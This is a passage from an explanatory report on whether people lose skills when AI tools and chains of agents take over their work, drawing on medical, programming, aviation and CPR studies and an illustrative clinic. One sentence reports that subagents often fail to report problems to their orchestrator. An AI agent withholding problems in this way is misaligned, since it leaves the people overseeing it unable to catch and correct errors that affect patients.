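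*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures did not clearly get worse, which would be hard to explain if doctors had really lost skill. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. But a doctor who looks less carefully might mainly miss small growths, so this objection isn't decisive.

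Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found on their own before it was introduced. This also complicates the explanation that they simply lost skill. The difference could be chance too. If it is real, either the doctors got so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

It is also puzzling that doctors with an average of 27.6 years of experience would lose a skill within three months. Budzyń and colleagues themselves argue that people this experienced are unlikely to change much over a few months, and conclude that the passage of time alone should not explain the result. They suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be a change in effort, which still matters to patients but might be easier to reverse. In a reply printed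 with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

A Norwegian trial has since followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth at least 5 mm across.

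| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a modest loss, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. The two studies counted different kinds of growth, however, so they are not directly comparable.

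The Norwegian trial has its own weaknesses. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced doctors did their final examinations an average of about 17 months after their first. Ordinary learning during that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. This would only partly reassure the clinic, because if its agents fail one morning, the staff will be in much the same position as the Polish doctors on a day without AI.

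Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced and the best doctors improved faster. Other things may have changed over those three years, so this is weak evidence that AI helped them. Still, two of the three studies found no loss.

### Programmers learning a new library

In a randomised trial on acquiring a skill, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

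The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it, a gap of about 15 percentage points (Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of about 50% with AI and 65% without. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

The quiz tested whether people could find errors, read code and understand the main ideas, but not whether they could write code. It therefore measured skills needed to judge an agent's work. The largest gap was in finding errors. A typical programmer ran into three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by solving those errors.

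How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| What they asked the AI to do | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Answer questions at first, then write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Write code and explain it | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
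| Write the code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI, or better. But these groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have both asked more questions and learned more.

The experiment took about an hour, and the participants didn't need to know Trio for their jobs, so it can't show whether the gap would last or whether people would catch up once they needed the skill. Still, avoiding AI may be harder than it sounds. In two of the pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants used AI despite instructions not to.

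### Other tests without the AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in three larger experiments with school-level tasks. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the answers already loaded. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

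| Task | People | Solved by those who had used AI | Solved by those who had not had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers left out people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants who had AI could use it to solve enough to stay in. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to six points. People who had used AI also skipped more problems in all three experiments, though the difference in the second could be due to chance.

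A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. But the people with AI had missed some practice, and may have been less willing to struggle once they lost access to it. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had little reason to try hard. In the second experiment, people who mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. Participants again chose how to use the AI, so this gap may partly reflect differences between the people who made each choice.

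A smaller study gave more mixed results. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could buy hints from an AI. Every group got better at the puzzles. In the final test, accuracy did not differ between the groups, but people who had been offered cheap hints took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had no AI. People who did more of the thinking themselves improved more, but how often they asked for help did not predict improvement after adjusting for initial ability and the share of time they spent working on their own.

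*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes another null result, in which Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people while they had it and left them neither better nor worse afterwards. The AI tool's design may also matter. In a study of high-school maths by Bastani and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, practising with GPT-4 lowered students' results when they later worked without AI, but a version set up as a tutor did less harm.

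Most of these tests took place minutes after people had used the AI. They are good evidence that letting an AI supply the answers can displace practice, but weak evidence about how a professional's skills change over ten years.

### What a longer chain might add

Nearly all of these studies are about one person using one tool, and none tested people who supervise a chain of agents. Any claim about how a chain affects people's skills is therefore an inference.

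The main reason to expect a larger loss is that a chain gives people less feedback. A doctor using the polyp detector still steers the camera and sees the same images as the AI. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial still had the code in front of them and ran it themselves. But someone at the top of a chain may see only a final summary. If the triage agent misreads a record and another agent corrects it, the clinic's manager learns nothing from the mistake or the correction. Stojanovska and colleagues found that subagents often fail to report problems even to their orchestrator, so the person above them is likely to hear about even fewer.

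The feedback that does arrive may come too late for people to learn much from it. If a patient gets worse three weeks after the agents moved the appointment, the doctor may never connect the two events. Bainbridge's third step, that people learn by acting and seeing what happens, fails on both counts.

Shen and Tamkin also expect, though they did not test it, that people will learn less from tools that act on their own than from a chat assistant, because even writing a question makes a person think about the problem.

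Two things could make the effect smaller. Someone who runs many agents sees the results of far more jobs in a year than someone who does the work themselves, and may become good at giving instructions and recognising typical failures, although this practice will not teach the clinic's manager which symptoms are urgent. A skill can also survive elsewhere in the chain. The triage company's experts may go on sorting records to test their agent, even if nobody at the clinic does, but this helps the clinic only if it can reach those experts when the agent fails.

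### Where future supervisors will come from

Even if today's experts keep their skills, they will eventually retire. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The same could happen with agents. Companies are likely to give them junior work first because it is simple and easy to check, but people learn to judge harder cases by doing that work. Each employer also has a reason to leave the training to others, since a nurse trained at one clinic can take a job at another.

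The delay makes this risky. Suppose a region has 100 nurses who can sort patients reliably, 5% of them leave each year, and it takes five years to train a new one. If clinics stop training because agents do the sorting, 77 nurses are left after five years. If the clinics then start training again, the number still falls to about 60 before the first new nurse is ready. Gan and Gan make a similar calculation for a single organisation. If it loses 10% of its skill each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, it has to start with about 37% more skill than it needs.

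Experienced people are also harder to recruit quickly than beginners. Gan and Gan cite ICLR, a large AI conference, where submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The list of reviewers more than doubled in the first year of a reciprocal reviewing rule. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, grew by only 31.9%, so each had more papers to handle.

Fewer experts may be enough if agents reduce the need for them. If agents become so reliable that the region needs only 30 nurses who can sort patients, 60 will be plenty. AI could also speed up training, as the results for programmers who asked for explanations suggest. The risk of a shortage is greatest if agents take over junior work well before they can work without expert supervision.

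The Next Web reports that companies are already hiring fewer juniors, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*).

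These figures measure the number of jobs, not the skills people learn in them. A company could hire as many juniors as before and still produce few supervisors if the juniors spend their days approving what agents have done. Another company could hire half as many juniors and train more supervisors if each junior regularly sorts real records and finds out which patients later got worse.

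## Can skills be kept by giving work back to people?

Regular practice can maintain some skills, and a few minutes a month may be enough for a simple physical skill such as resuscitation. There is much less evidence that practice maintains medical judgement, which the clinic's staff would need to sort patients or check the agents' sorting. Nobody appears to have tested whether giving work back helps people who oversee a chain of agents keep their skills. The practice work can also serve as a check on the agents if the person does it independently.

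### What Google DeepMind proposes

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegation system should occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to an agent, purely to maintain their skills. They accept that this makes the system a little less efficient. They also suggest requiring human experts to explain their judgements in detail or to add a "pre-mortem", a forecast of how the decision might fail.

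One proposal for junior staff is "curriculum-aware" routing, which would track each person's progress and assign tasks at the limit of their ability. An agent might share the work or supply a template at first, then withdraw this help as the person improved. In a clinic, a new nurse could start with records in which the agent had marked the worrying symptoms, move on to unmarked records, and finally sort patients alone.

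Tomašev and colleagues prefer giving work back to people over letting juniors watch agents at work. Beane's research on robotic surgery, described in Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), offers some support for that preference. The expert at the console controlled the operation, and trainees had less to do. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees had to find their own.

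*Intelligent AI Delegation* tests none of these proposals. The nearest evidence comes from flight simulators, resuscitation courses and experiments with people learning to program.

### Ten minutes of manual work

The most direct test of giving work back to people dates from 1996. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software monitored the engines. The software missed some engine faults, which the participants were supposed to catch. After 40 minutes, some participants took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes and then handed it back.

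*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy report edited by Morrison (1993), gives results from an experiment of the same design with 18 non-pilots. Before the manual spell, they caught about 35% of the faults the software missed. In the first ten minutes after it, they caught about 60%, while people who had left the task to the software throughout caught about 30%. The advantage then shrank. In a follow-up experiment, a second manual spell half an hour after the first kept detection above its original level. Experienced pilots also improved after a manual spell.

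People don't forget how to read an engine gauge in 40 minutes, so the manual work probably restored their attention, not a lost skill. The result is still useful for anyone who has to watch agents for hours, but it provides little evidence on whether ten minutes of sorting patients would help a nurse who hasn't done it for a year.

The length of the manual spell may matter too. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested repeated five-minute manual spells with 54 students. The students caught more faults while they had the task, but the improvement disappeared when the software took over again. Very frequent switching could do harm. In a preliminary analysis of another experiment in Morrison's collection, people who more often switched a steering task between manual and automatic control performed worse.

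### Practice in aviation and resuscitation

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to periodically fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially entire flights. The captain decides when this is sensible, based on the weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience.

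The FAA does not say how many hours of manual flying pilots need, and it advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also warns that pilots know many of the standard hand-flown exercises so well that doing well on them may not show underlying skill. It recommends adding unexpected situations, partly because accident reports show that pilots' manual errors in abnormal events often come from weak mental skills.

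Research on cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is more specific about how much practice people need. The review *Basic Life Support Training Methods for Health Science Students* describes a study that 606 American nursing students completed. Some practised on a mannequin for six minutes a month. The others had no practice after their initial course, and over the year their compressions became shallower and they delivered less air. The two groups did not differ in the rate of their compressions or where they placed their hands, so some parts of the skill needed less practice than others.

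Longer gaps between sessions may also work. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between training intervals of three and six months and suggested that six may be enough. But the estimated scores for compression depth were 83% at three months and 75% at six, up from 60% at the start, so a larger study might find the shorter interval better. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, wrote that researchers had not established the best interval.

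Offering practice may not be enough to maintain skills. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of CPR training for children's emergencies, includes one study that gave participants unlimited refresher sessions and found no lasting improvement.

CPR suits refresher training because the steps stay the same and a mannequin can measure each compression. Sorting patients requires judgement about records that all differ, and the right answer may not be clear for weeks. A clinic could copy the short, scheduled sessions used in CPR training, but it would have to find out for itself how many its nurses need.

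### Using AI without losing the practice

People can also practise while an AI helps them, if it leaves them enough of the thinking. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that in the school maths trial by Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice results by 48% but lowered results by 17% in a later exam without AI. Yao reports that students whose AI tutor gave hints also did better in practice, but without the loss in the exam. Because the researchers assigned the tools, this is stronger evidence than the patterns Shen and Tamkin found among programmers who chose how to use AI.

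*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) is the closest test of requiring people to give reasons. In the experiment, 78 novice programmers worked without AI, with unrestricted AI, or with AI and an "explanation gate", which required them to explain why the AI's code worked before they could use it. A second AI graded each explanation and, if it was too weak, asked guiding questions until the programmer gave a better one.

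The two groups with AI produced equally good software, and both did better than the group without it. Everyone then had 30 minutes to maintain a program without AI. Of those who had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had gone through the gate. The gate seems to have preserved a good deal of understanding without making the software worse. The session took two hours, so nobody knows whether the benefit would last a month. Tomašev and colleagues also want experts to give reasons, but experts may gain less from explaining what they already understand.

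Some people keep or gain skill without any special design. Yao summarises a three-month trial by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers who had used AI later did better without it than a control group. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them scored either well or badly. The AI may have sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. Yao also describes a call centre where workers handled chats faster during outages of the AI assistant than they had before they first used it.

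The University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a study in which law students who had used AI in the early stages of their work later wrote better legal analyses without it. The researchers suggest that AI improved the students' initial work, which may have given them a better foundation for the later task without making them better at legal reasoning.

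### Knowing what a junior can do alone

Skill-aware routing needs an accurate estimate of each person's ability, but work done with AI is a poor guide to it. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Some began to solve more problems at the first attempt and with fewer corrections. A routing system might count this as a gain in skill and assign them harder work, even if the improvement came from using AI.

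After the release of ChatGPT, however, most users with a stronger version of this pattern improved slightly less in the site's rated contests. A pattern one standard deviation stronger went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear link among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. One explanation is that the qualifying rounds selected people who used AI to practise rather than to avoid practising. This is only a plausible reading, because the differences are correlations and Yao could not observe who used AI.

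Software can track learning well if it is designed to. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that tutoring platforms routinely log each step a student takes and estimate individual skills, whereas large datasets from everyday AI use contain no learning outcomes. The clinic's scheduling agent would record how many lists a nurse had approved but not how well she could sort one herself, so she would need an occasional short test without the agent.

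It is also unclear whether help should come first or last. Tomašev and colleagues would start with help and withdraw it. *Epistemological Debt* (2026), a proposal for software teams, would instead have programmers who are new to some code, however senior, work out and defend a change without AI before using AI on that part of the program. Starting alone shows what a person can do, but a beginner may get stuck. The clinic could reasonably start new nurses with help and ask experienced nurses who join from elsewhere to sort some records alone first.

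### An hour of sorting in the clinic

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the clinic's receptionist sorts 5% of the 400 appointments by hand. At three minutes each, those 20 appointments take an hour, compared with 20 hours for the whole list, so the clinic keeps 95% of the time that the agents save.

If she sorts the records by medical urgency, that hour achieves very little. She has no medical training, so she has no triage skill to maintain, and nobody learns much if she disagrees with the triage agent. It would be better for her to use the hour to rebook 20 patients herself, because she would have to do that if the scheduling agent failed. She might also notice that the agent keeps offering dates when there is no bus to the clinic.

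A nurse should do the medical sorting, without seeing the triage agent's answers. The clinic can then compare the two lists and ask a doctor to settle any disagreements. If the 20 records are a random sample and the nurse recognises every misplaced patient she reads, the comparison has these chances of exposing a problem:

| Urgent patients the agent misplaced, out of 400 records | Chance that the nurse's 20 records include at least one |
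|---|---|
| 12 | 46% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 1 | 5% |

One hour is therefore a weak safeguard for a single list. It is better at catching a mistake that an agent makes repeatedly. If the agents handled a similar list every week and misplaced four patients each time, ten weekly sessions would have an 87% chance of finding at least one misplaced patient. The comparison could also reveal that the nurse and the agent define "urgent" differently. But if both overlook the same warning sign, their agreement will be falsely reassuring.

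A random sample is also poor practice for the nurse. With 12 urgent patients among 400, her 20 records would include an average of 0.6 urgent patients, so in many sessions she wouldn't see one. The clinic could give her ten random records and ten difficult old ones with known outcomes. She would get more practice with hard cases and quick feedback on her answers. However, the check on the agent would be weaker, since ten random records have only a 27% chance of including at least one of 12 misplaced patients.

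### Risks to patients and pressure from competitors

Patients could get worse service if an out-of-practice nurse makes decisions the agent would have made better. The clinic can avoid most of this risk by having the agent sort those patients too, and keeping an appointment if either the nurse or the agent marks it urgent. The nurse's mistakes could then lead to unnecessary appointments, but they would never remove one that a patient needs. Too many extra appointments would still be a problem, because only one doctor is working that week.

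This safeguard doesn't suit every job, since two pilots can't fly the same plane in different ways and keep the better result. Airlines practise dangerous manoeuvres in simulators and choose suitable conditions for hand flying with passengers on board. ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee, recommended that airlines formally assess the risks of this hand flying before writing their policies on it.

Competition is a harder problem. A weekly session takes about 50 hours of a nurse's time a year, and a rival clinic that skips it can use the savings to lower its prices. Patients are unlikely to notice the difference until the agents fail. A regulator could remove this advantage by making practice compulsory, as Tomašev and colleagues propose for agents' safety checks on sensitive tasks.

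American airlines must already train their pilots in several manual manoeuvres, including recovery from a stall, so none can save money by leaving them out. But the FAA's advice on hand flying during ordinary flights is not binding, so an airline could gain a small advantage by ignoring it. A compulsory number of practice hours for clinics would be hard to justify while nobody knows how much practice sorting records requires. A regulator could instead require staff to pass an occasional test on unfamiliar records and let each clinic decide how to prepare its staff.

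### Which skills to keep

Some skills are not worth practising for an hour a week. If machines do a job reliably better than people, having people practise it may add cost and mistakes for no benefit. But a machine that is better on average can still be unavailable on a given day or wrong about a given patient. Yao similarly argues that losing routine skills looks harmless only if AI is always available and reliable.

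A clinic can therefore ask who must take over if the agents fail, and who must judge whether their work is right.

| Task | Who must take over? | Who must judge the result? | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding free times in the calendar | Nobody, if the job can wait for a repair | Software can check for double bookings | No special practice |
| Translating letters to patients | An outside translator | The same translator | A contract with the translator |
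| Rebooking patients by phone | The receptionist | The receptionist and the patients | Occasional practice for the receptionist |
| Sorting patients by urgency | A nurse or doctor, on the same day | A nurse or doctor | Regular practice for several people |

A skill is most worth keeping when the clinic would need it sooner than anyone could relearn it. If the manager starts the rescheduling a month before the closure, the agents can fail for two days without harm, and nobody has to take over. But if the agents also sort patients who call in the morning, someone must be able to take over from the agents within minutes.

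To answer the second question, the clinic has to find out whether a person can judge the work without being able to do it. A receptionist can confirm that a letter has the right date without knowing how the software wrote it, but checking the urgent list takes much the same skill as making it. A second AI could help with the checking, but it may miss the same errors as the first, so a person must be able to judge the work of both.

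The answers can change as agents improve. If the clinic records each disagreement between the nurse and the triage agent, and the doctor has sided with the agent every time for two years, the nurse's sorting probably adds little as a check. The clinic could then stop the weekly comparison and give her only enough practice to take over on a morning when the agent is down.
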